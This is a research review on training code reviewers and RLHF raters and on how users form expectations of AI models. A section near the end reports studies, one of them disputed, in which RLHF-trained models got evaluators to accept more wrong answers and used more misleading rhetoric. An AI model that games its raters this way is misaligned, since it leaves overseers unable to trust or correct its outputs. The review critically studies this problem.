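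The questions about explaining bugs also started from tests that had already failed, so learners knew the program was wrong. A reviewer usually has to discover this first. An assessment of that ability would need to include correct programs as well as faulty ones, and count how many correct ones people reject.

Pădurean and colleagues' experiment was much larger but had the same limitation. In an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, 917 students asked GPT-4o-mini for programs. Whenever the model wrote a correct program, the system tried to plant a small bug in it. Students saw which tests had failed and could edit the code or ask the model again.

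When the first program a student received for a task had a planted bug, the student's next attempt succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the bug was the model's own. The planted bugs were in otherwise correct programs, so they needed smaller repairs. Students who edited the code typically changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for one of the model's own. The higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that students understood planted bugs better.

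The study shows how students repair code, but not whether the exercise made them better at it, because it had no untrained group and no test before or after. The exercise could even have taught students to distrust all generated code. About 93% of the first programs they received were faulty, so a student who assumed every program was wrong would nearly always have been right. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that future studies plant bugs for only some students and later test everyone on new problems.

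### Security courses and reported confidence

There is even less evidence that courses in finding security flaws improve detection. In *Enabling Secure Coding*, Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025) tried a training platform with 18 developers at an industry workshop. The developers first looked for vulnerabilities on their own and commented on them. They could then consult a chatbot, revise their comments and repair the code.

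The researchers reported a survey of the developers. They did not report how many vulnerabilities each developer found before and after consulting the chatbot, although the study's design would have allowed it. Twelve of the 18 developers were at least somewhat confident that they could spot vulnerabilities, and 12 agreed that language models enhance detection. These answers don't show whether anyone found more flaws, and the study had no comparison group or later test.

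In the chat records, most of the 28 submissions the researchers analysed began with a message such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" The chatbot had no list of the right answers, so its reply could be wrong. Developers who treat such a reply as feedback may learn the chatbot's mistakes.

Programmers' confidence in generated code is a poor substitute for testing it. Amburi and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 33 people wrote security-related code with an AI assistant and 14 wrote it without one. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but remained confident that it was secure.

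Frazier and Damevski (2026), in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, randomly assigned 71 students to see either a vulnerability planted in their own project or a textbook example of the same kind of flaw. Students liked seeing their own code, but those who saw it rated their understanding at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.40 in the textbook group. None of the differences in self-rated learning was significant. The students never had to find a vulnerability in new code, so the experiment can't show which kind of example teaches detection better.

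Glas and colleagues recommend that courses have learners evaluate AI-generated code critically and work through real vulnerabilities. The advice is reasonable, but their article is a briefing paper and they did not test it.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, yet their eye movements gave no sign of more thorough reading. The researchers did not score how many faults participants found, so the extra time is not evidence that they found more.

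### Teaching a method of reading

Better evidence that people can learn to inspect software comes from the 1990s. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students look for faults in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Students who followed a procedure for finding a particular class of fault found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method, and those who used a checklist did no better than those with no set method.

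Basili and colleagues tested a related approach with professional developers at NASA in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). Each reader took the role of a user, a designer or a tester and did some of that person's work. A tester, for example, wrote test cases from the document and noted where vague or contradictory passages made this impossible. Teams that combined these roles found significantly more defects than teams that read in their usual way. However, the developers used their usual method first and the new one second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

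Both experiments used documents written by people, so they did not test whether the same methods help with generated code. They do suggest that a course should have reviewers produce something, such as the failing test in the example above. A list of typical AI mistakes may add little by itself.

### Whether relying on AI weakens the skill

Programmers have traditionally learned to find faults by fixing their own, and they may get less of this practice if an AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment for the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library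 without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and fairly large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The group with AI was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had to deal with more errors of their own, typically three compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

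How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
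| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to learn may have asked more questions. The groups are also very small, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Still, those who left the checking to the AI scored lowest, and that habit is the most likely to deprive future reviewers of practice.

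The experiment shows that people learned less about something new, but it does not show that they lost existing skills. Participants took the quiz right after the two tasks, and it did not include reviewing a model's code. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, but they did not test one.

Other studies suggest the same. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it. But these people had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the others in more than their use of AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice. One sign was fewer quick attempts to fix a failed program.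 This suggests less practice in debugging, but Yao inferred AI use partly from that pattern, so it isn't evidence that AI caused it.

### Other assistants, languages and larger changes

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether training in reviewing one assistant's code helps people review another's. Nor does any appear to have tested whether the skill transfers between programming languages, or from short functions to the large changes that agents make. HypoCompass comes closest, because its learners practised on bugs generated by GPT-3.5 and were tested on different bugs made by people, so the gain was not limited to one model's mistakes. But the programs were short introductory exercises, and the learners took the second test immediately after practising.

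Skill at judging one assistant's code may carry over to another's, because a specification and its boundary cases do not depend on which model wrote the code.

The mistakes that are easy to miss differ between programming languages. In C, reading one position past the end of a list may go unnoticed, while in Python it stops the program with an error, so even an obvious test would reveal the fault. But if the code reads position −1, Python returns the last item without an error. A C programmer who moves to Python might still think to test both ends of a list, but would have to learn which mistakes cause no error in Python.

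Large changes are even harder to judge, because the fault may lie in how several files work together. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' study had up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines, and the function above has only six lines. A reviewer with thousands of new lines can't trace every value. They have to decide which parts to read closely and which to leave to automatic tests, and none of the courses taught people how to do that.

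## Training raters to score the quality of AI answers

A reviewer can test a program by running it, but developers rely on raters to grade answers that can't be tested this way, such as summaries or medical advice. Developers prepare raters with screening tests, written guidelines and practice. Most of this preparation is meant to make raters agree with the developers and with each other. Few projects have checked whether it also makes raters more accurate.

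### How ratings train a model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Raters saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The researchers used about 65,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any summary a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer summary A to summary B:

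P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 69%. If the rater chooses A, the prediction error, or loss, is −ln(0.69), about 0.37, and training changes the scores only a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln(0.31), about 1.17, and training changes the scores more, raising B's relative to A's.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarising model to earn higher rewards. The reward is the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

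R = r − β ln(π_new / π_original)

Here π_new and π_original are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to the summary, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The reward model therefore applies the raters' habits, including any preference for length, to summaries that no rater has seen. OpenAI's models began writing longer summaries, though this explained only part of their success. When the results were adjusted for length, raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the adjustment.

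### How OpenAI prepared its raters

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters and researchers had different ideas of quality, and the model learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore began by comparing many summaries themselves. They discussed their disagreements with a few raters before writing instructions for a larger group.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

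The checks continued during the main work. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed afterwards. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. Most batches also included comparisons between human summaries and those of one fixed model. How often raters preferred the human summaries stayed about the same, so there was no sign that their standards were drifting.

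| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Researchers with each other, after discussion | about 95% |
| Raters with each other, on the training data | 72% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the raters seem to have learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just discussed a comparison no longer judge it independently.

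These figures don't show how much the training contributed, because there was no untrained comparison group and the team also dismissed its weakest raters. Higher agreement also did not always improve the reward model, which got no better when the researchers left out the choices of raters who agreed with them less often.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a similar procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. The team aimed for at least 75% agreement on both, but did not apply the threshold strictly. The contractors then received training, detailed instructions and access to a chat room for questions. They ranked four to nine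 answers at a time, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs for the reward model.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a group of unscreened raters from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently isn't necessary for high agreement. It may still have been worthwhile, because OpenAI wanted raters who noticed harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and agreement doesn't measure either.

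OpenAI also tested whether preferences held across raters. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6%. The preferences were therefore widely shared, though they could still be mistaken.

### What recent projects disclose

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists much the same steps: clear instructions, guidance for difficult cases, screening, and checks that raters agree with each other and with experts. It is hard to find published accounts that describe the raters behind current commercial models in as much detail as OpenAI's early accounts did. More is known about the experts who grade benchmarks.

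HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and involved 262 physicians. Physicians also judged whether answers met 34 of the more general criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these grades for 29,511 answers, so only two physicians graded most answers, which leaves no majority when they disagree.

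The usual measure of agreement on these grades is macro F1, which gives equal weight to the labels "met" and "not met" and reaches 1 when all the labels match. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench automatically, scored 0.709 against the physicians' labels, so it agreed with individual physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. This doesn't show that it was more accurate than they were, because the physicians' own labels are the only standard for correctness.

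In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between pairs of medical answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time on average, which is close to the figures for OpenAI's contractors. (In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of physicians agrees, so the rate is 55.2% plus a third of 44.8%.) The physicians matched the original choices of ordinary users only 60% to 64% of the time, so a model trained on users' preferences would learn a somewhat different idea of a good medical answer.

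For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors for the software company Salesforce first scored the same five conversations alone. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements on each of eight qualities, and agreed how to interpret unclear parts of the guidelines. After that, they scored the full set of 209 recordings.

Written guidelines can fail if raters don't first practice on items with agreed answers. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored how consistently a model reasoned about moral questions. Under the guidelines, reasoning that stayed within one ethical framework should have scored 85 to 100 points, and reasoning that switched frameworks three or more times should have scored 20 to 50. Only 23 of the 90 scores fell within the prescribed range, and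 the scores had no clear relation to the number of switches. The rating form did not mark the switches, so raters had to find them in the text and may have counted them differently. A few practice items would probably have revealed the problem before the main work began.

Raters may also need different preparation for different qualities. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members who graded health chatbots found accuracy hard to judge, but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Raters who lack medical knowledge need more than better guidelines to judge the accuracy of health answers.

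### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have studied how to train raters for decades, mostly with managers who rate employees. Early courses warned raters about common errors, such as giving everyone high scores, but produced inconsistent results. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative now known as frame-of-reference training. *Beyond rating accuracy* explains that this training aims to give raters a shared idea of good and poor performance on each quality they rate.

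The trainer first defines each quality to be scored and describes what earns a high, medium or low score. Raters then score sample answers and compare their scores with reference scores, which experts have usually agreed on in advance. The trainer explains the differences, and the raters try again with new samples.

OpenAI's guidelines for rating summaries allow at most 5 points out of 7 for accuracy if a summary adds anything that the original post does not mention, however small. Suppose a post describes a trip to the beach, and a summary adds that the trip is on a Saturday. A new rater gives the summary a 6 because the mistake seems harmless. The trainer shows the rater the reference score of 5 and explains the rule. The rater should then apply the same rule if the next summary contains an invented name or price.

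Woehr and Huffcutt combined the early experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis and found an average gain in accuracy of about 0.8 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found a smaller average gain of about 0.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 79% of untrained raters with a gain of 0.8, and about 69% with a gain of 0.5.

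Part of this gain may come from practice. *Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, compared the components of the training with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Instruction in how to rate accurately made raters agree more but did not add to their accuracy, so measuring only agreement would have made the instruction look effective.

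This research usually measures accuracy by how close raters' scores are to the experts' reference scores. If the experts overlooked an error, raters learn from the training to overlook it too. No published experiment appears to have given raters frame-of-reference training on one AI model's answers and then measured their accuracy on another's.

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two raters judge whether 20 answers are correct. Ten are correct and ten are wrong, and in each group, six sound confident and four sound cautious.

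At first, the raters check the facts separately. Each judges 14 answers correctly and six incorrectly. Two of their mistakes are on the same answers, so they agree on 12 answers and disagree on eight. Their manager asks them to agree more often, so they meet and decide to accept confident answers and reject cautious ones, because that rule is easy to apply.

| Kind of answer | Number | Both raters' verdict after the meeting | Right verdicts |
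|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 6 | Accept | 6 |
| Correct and cautious | 4 | Reject | 0 |
| Wrong and confident | 6 | Accept | 0 |
| Wrong and cautious | 4 | Reject | 4 |

Agreement has risen from 60% to 100%, while accuracy has fallen from 70% to 50%. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to reward confidence and ignore correctness. Before the meeting, every disagreement also showed the manager that one of the raters was wrong, but now there are no disagreements to investigate.

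Agreement between two people sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on 73% of questions, the 27% on which they disagree contributes 13.5 points to their average accuracy. That average can therefore be anywhere from 13.5%, if they are always wrong when they agree, to 86.5%, if they are always right when they agree.

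To measure raters' accuracy, a developer needs answers whose correctness it has established in another way, for instance by giving specialists more time and access to sources. This is impossible for many qualities. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts applied the same criteria to the same conversations and sometimes reached different but reasonable conclusions. The researchers warn against treating the experts' scores as correct answers. For such qualities, a developer can only say whose standard the raters have learned.

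### Professional translators and crowdworkers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared how professional translators and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rate translations. The translations were of news texts, from English to German and from Chinese to English, and were produced by humans and by the best translation systems of 2020. Crowdworkers and six professionals per language pair rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

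For each pair, a separate group of six professionals trained in the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) method marked each error and its severity. A serious error usually counts as 5 points and a minor one as 1, so a sentence with one serious mistranslation and two slightly clumsy phrases scores 7. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores.

| | Crowdworkers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Trained professionals (error points) |
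|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human | 5.18 | 4.79 | 1.02 |
| English to German, machine | 5.00 | 3.68 | 2.41 |
| Chinese to English, human | 5.06 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Chinese to English, machine | 5.01 | 3.98 | 5.33 |

Crowdworkers saw almost no difference between human and machine translations. For Chinese to English, they ranked one machine system above both human translations. The professionals ranked every human translation first, including a deliberately free German version that the crowdworkers had ranked fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

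The first two columns show the effect of choosing different people, because both groups used the same scale. The last column reflects both training and a different method, and the study can't separate their effects. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in mostly the same order, but marking errors was more useful for telling similar systems apart.

Training did not make the professionals equally strict. In Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient of the six gave an average of 3.50 error points and the strictest gave 6.27, although each rated a similar amount of text from every system. That even split meant a strict rater made every system look worse by about the same amount. If the strictest rater had judged only one system, that system would have looked much worse than it was.

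The comparison has no independent set of correct scores. Freitag and colleagues treat the trained professionals' scores as the standard, so the evidence against the crowdworkers is largely that they disagreed with the professionals. This is still good evidence, because the professionals' knowledge of translation is directly relevant to judging whether a text has kept its meaning.

### Expert and lay judges of fiction

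Chakrabarty and Dhillon made a similar comparison for literary writing, where there is no original meaning to check. Their experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading US university writing programmes, and their lay judges were 131 college-educated people recruited online. Both groups compared passages of 200 to 450 words by human writers and AI models, each in the style of a well-known author, without knowing which came from an AI. Three experts and five lay judges saw each pair, and the majority decided.

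At first, the AI models worked only from instructions and sample passages. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on the complete works of individual authors.

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the human passage | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions and samples (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

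With 150 pairs, the lay judges' 44% is too close to half to show that they preferred either kind of writing. The experts clearly preferred the human passages at first and the AI passages after fine-tuning.

Experts also agreed with each other much more often than lay judges did. The researchers measured this with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges. If judges chose both kinds of passage equally often, these figures would mean that two experts agreed on about 70% to 84% of pairs, and two lay judges on about 54% to 61%.

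The judges' explanations help account for the gap. Lay judges often preferred the passage that flowed better or was easier to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote more, quoted particular phrases and discussed the narrator's voice. This suggests that their education gave them a shared standard, like the one frame-of-reference training tries to create. But people with the same education may also learn the same tastes from it, and their agreement can't show whether those tastes are right.

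The experts' change of preference shows that a developer can't reuse their verdicts on one version of a model for the next, even when the same experts are available. It doesn't show that their judgement failed on a new model, because the fine-tuned passages may have been better. Some of the change could also have another cause, since the second comparison used only 30 of the original 50 authors and one model instead of three.

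### Separating selection from training

Talent may explain part of the professionals' advantage in both studies, as it may for the editors who recognised AI text. The results support hiring professionals, but they give little evidence of how much a crowdworker could learn from a course.

Screening causes the same confusion on a smaller scale. Suppose a company recruits 45 raters, of whom 35 are right 62% of the time and ten are right 45% of the time. Their overall accuracy is about 58%. If the company gives all of them a course that teaches nothing and then dismisses the weakest ten, accuracy rises to 62%. To test the course, the company would have to screen people first, then randomly assign them to a trained or an untrained group.

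### When the model changes

For their 2024 comparison of models before and after RLHF, Wen and colleagues recruited 45 people to judge answers about long passages and 20 students to judge programs. Everyone practised on ten items. The researchers then removed people who were very inaccurate, simply agreed with the model, cheated or worked carelessly, which left 35 people judging answers about passages and ten judging programs.

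These evaluators judged output for 250 questions or problems in each set-up, without knowing which model had produced it. The RLHF training used automatic substitutes for human approval as its reward. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong output accepted, before and after RLHF |
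|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 59% is worse than guessing. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the later model, so a few weak evaluators did not cause the increase. Evaluators also spent about as much time on the later model's output as on the earlier model's, so a lack of effort did not cause it either. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, the share of wrong output that people accepted rose much less.

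The cause of the increase is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not reward correctness.

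Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had hardly changed in the original experiment. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with people. In a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend their design, arguing that many companies also have to shorten texts and that real raters rarely have time to check a long source.

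The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but the same evaluators, with the same preparation, still made many more errors on the later model's output.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF increased both satisfaction and misleading language. The share of answers with the top rating rose to over 80%, while empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more frequent. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' concern, but it doesn't show how often trained raters mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

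Raters who have practised on an earlier model's mistakes could pass every check and still miss many of its successor's errors. Suppose they catch 90% of the kinds of error in their practice items but only 40% of other kinds. If half of the new model's errors are of other kinds, they will catch 65% of its errors, while their score on the old practice items stays at 90%. They could also still agree with each other, because people who have learned from the same examples are likely to miss the same errors.

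OpenAI's check for drifting standards would not have caught this because it repeatedly used summaries from one fixed model. It could reveal a change in the raters but not a new kind of mistake in the answers. After each update, a developer could add a sample of the current model's answers to the shared pool and have specialists, working without a tight time limit, establish which are correct. That would at least measure the raters' accuracy on the answers they now grade. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether retraining raters on such a sample restores their accuracy.

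## Carrying expectations from one model or task to another

Raters who have learned to spot an earlier model's mistakes can miss those of its successor, and readers who have learned one generator's style can fail to recognize another's. Untrained chatbot users face a similar problem. They can check only a few answers, so they use those to guess which other questions the model will get right.

### From one answer to the next question

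Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of guess the human generalisation function and write it as:

b(x | x', f)

Here f is the model, x' is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a question they have not. The value b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. Before seeing the answer to x', their belief was b(x | f), so the answer changed it by:

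Δ = b(x | x', f) − b(x | f)

Suppose a bookkeeper thinks there is a 70% chance that a model can count the overdue invoices in a list. The bookkeeper then sees it correctly calculate the monthly payment on a 30-year loan and becomes 95% sure that it can count the invoices, so Δ is 25 percentage points. This inference would be sensible for a person, because almost anyone who can work out a loan payment can count. But a language model may get the payment right and still miscount the invoices.

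Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's mind about the other, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would.

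BERT could also predict which new pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that considered only whether the first answer was right. People's inferences therefore follow patterns. The 81% probably overstates BERT's accuracy, though, because the researchers chose the test pairs from those BERT had rated most and least likely to change beliefs.

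Wrong answers influenced people's expectations more than right ones. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their expectations of a model after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. For instance, if a model fails an easy question about colours, people are likely to doubt its ability to answer chemistry questions, but a right answer about colours does little to convince them of that ability.

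### How a better model can lead to worse results

Suppose the bookkeeper has 100 tasks of each of three kinds. A right answer from the model saves a minute, and a wrong one takes nine minutes to correct later. Using the model saves time overall only if more than 90% of its answers are right.

| Right answers out of 100 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 100 | 100 |
| Loan payments | 40 | 100 |
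| Counting invoices | 50 | 60 |

The bookkeeper sees the old model get a loan payment wrong, so they use it only for sums and save 100 minutes. The new model gets the loan payment right, so the bookkeeper trusts it with every task, including counting. Its 260 right answers save 260 minutes, but its 40 wrong counts waste 360, for a net loss of 100 minutes. The new model is at least as good as the old one at every task, and it would have saved 200 minutes if the bookkeeper had not used it for counting.

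Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible whenever one model correctly answers everything another does and more, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. It would happen if users chose badly enough, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

They found real examples of the mistaken inference with Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem, and it tracked players swapping positions in one soccer puzzle but not in a nearly identical one. In each case, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

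To compare eight models, the researchers scored each one on how well people's beliefs would match its answers:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and α is the harm of trusting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of trusting a right one. The bookkeeper's α is 9. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match. The table shows three of the models and how confident a user would need to be before relying on them.

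| | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, did best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A likely reason is that GPT-4 answers more of the first questions correctly, which raises people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong.

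This is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. The beliefs in this comparison are BERT's estimates, not answers from people who had used each model, and the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. When α is very large, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people would trust wrong answers, so GPT-4 could score lowest and still give its users far fewer wrong answers than Alpaca.

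### Expectations across tasks and systems

People seem to think of an AI as generally good or generally bad. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They may be reasoning from what they know about other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. However, that experiment tested predictions about the model's preferences, not about whether its answers would be correct.

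*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's expectations of an AI carry over from one task to another. The 240 participants did three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task. For each question, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures.

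Participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 points more confident. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85% of the time would therefore start on travel plans about 12 points more confident than someone who finished grammar believing it was right 45% of the time.

Optimistic people may give high estimates for every task, which could explain part of this relation. But the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations for the next. Optimism can't explain that, because the order was random. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, since a system's abilities are often related, so its record on one task can be useful evidence about another.

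Participants also changed their minds slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would require:

Δb = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the strength of the person's initial belief, measured as a number of imaginary earlier answers. If someone starts at 70% with an n₀ of 4 and the first answer is wrong, their estimate should change by (0 − 0.70) / 5 = −0.14, a drop of 14 points to 56%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, which would leave the person in this example at 63%.

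The researchers worked out n₀ by asking people how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so people apparently adjusted less than they had predicted. Imprecise answers to those hypothetical questions could explain some of the shortfall. The shortfall still matters in practice because people's beliefs about the AI strongly predicted whether they let it answer.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

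### When an update breaks what users have learned

Accurate expectations can become wrong when a developer updates a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that the AI is reliable for elderly patients and no longer checks its predictions for them. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now in the predictions for elderly patients.

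Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

The researchers tested the effect of updating the AI in a game where people decided whether objects were defective. For each object, players could accept the AI's verdict or pay for a perfect check and break even. Accepting a verdict earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 if it was wrong. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when the AI failed, for example whenever an object was both blue and square.

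Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated AI made errors only on a subset of the objects it had misjudged before, such as small blue squares. For others, the update was incompatible, meaning that the AI began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The table shows possible results for 100 objects under the game's payments, assuming that all the errors after the incompatible update are new.

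| | No update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | – | 80/80 = 100% | 65/80 = 81% |
| Earnings if the player keeps the old rule | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the player learns the new rule | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a player who keeps the old rule still accepts 80 verdicts, but 15 of them are now wrong. The player earns $2.60 from the 65 correct verdicts and loses $2.40 on the wrong ones.

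In the experiment, compatible updates improved the teams' performance, but players who got an incompatible update had to learn the AI's errors again and did worse than players who got no update. These players saw the result after every object and could describe the errors with two or three visible features. People who use a language model without such feedback could take much longer to notice a change.

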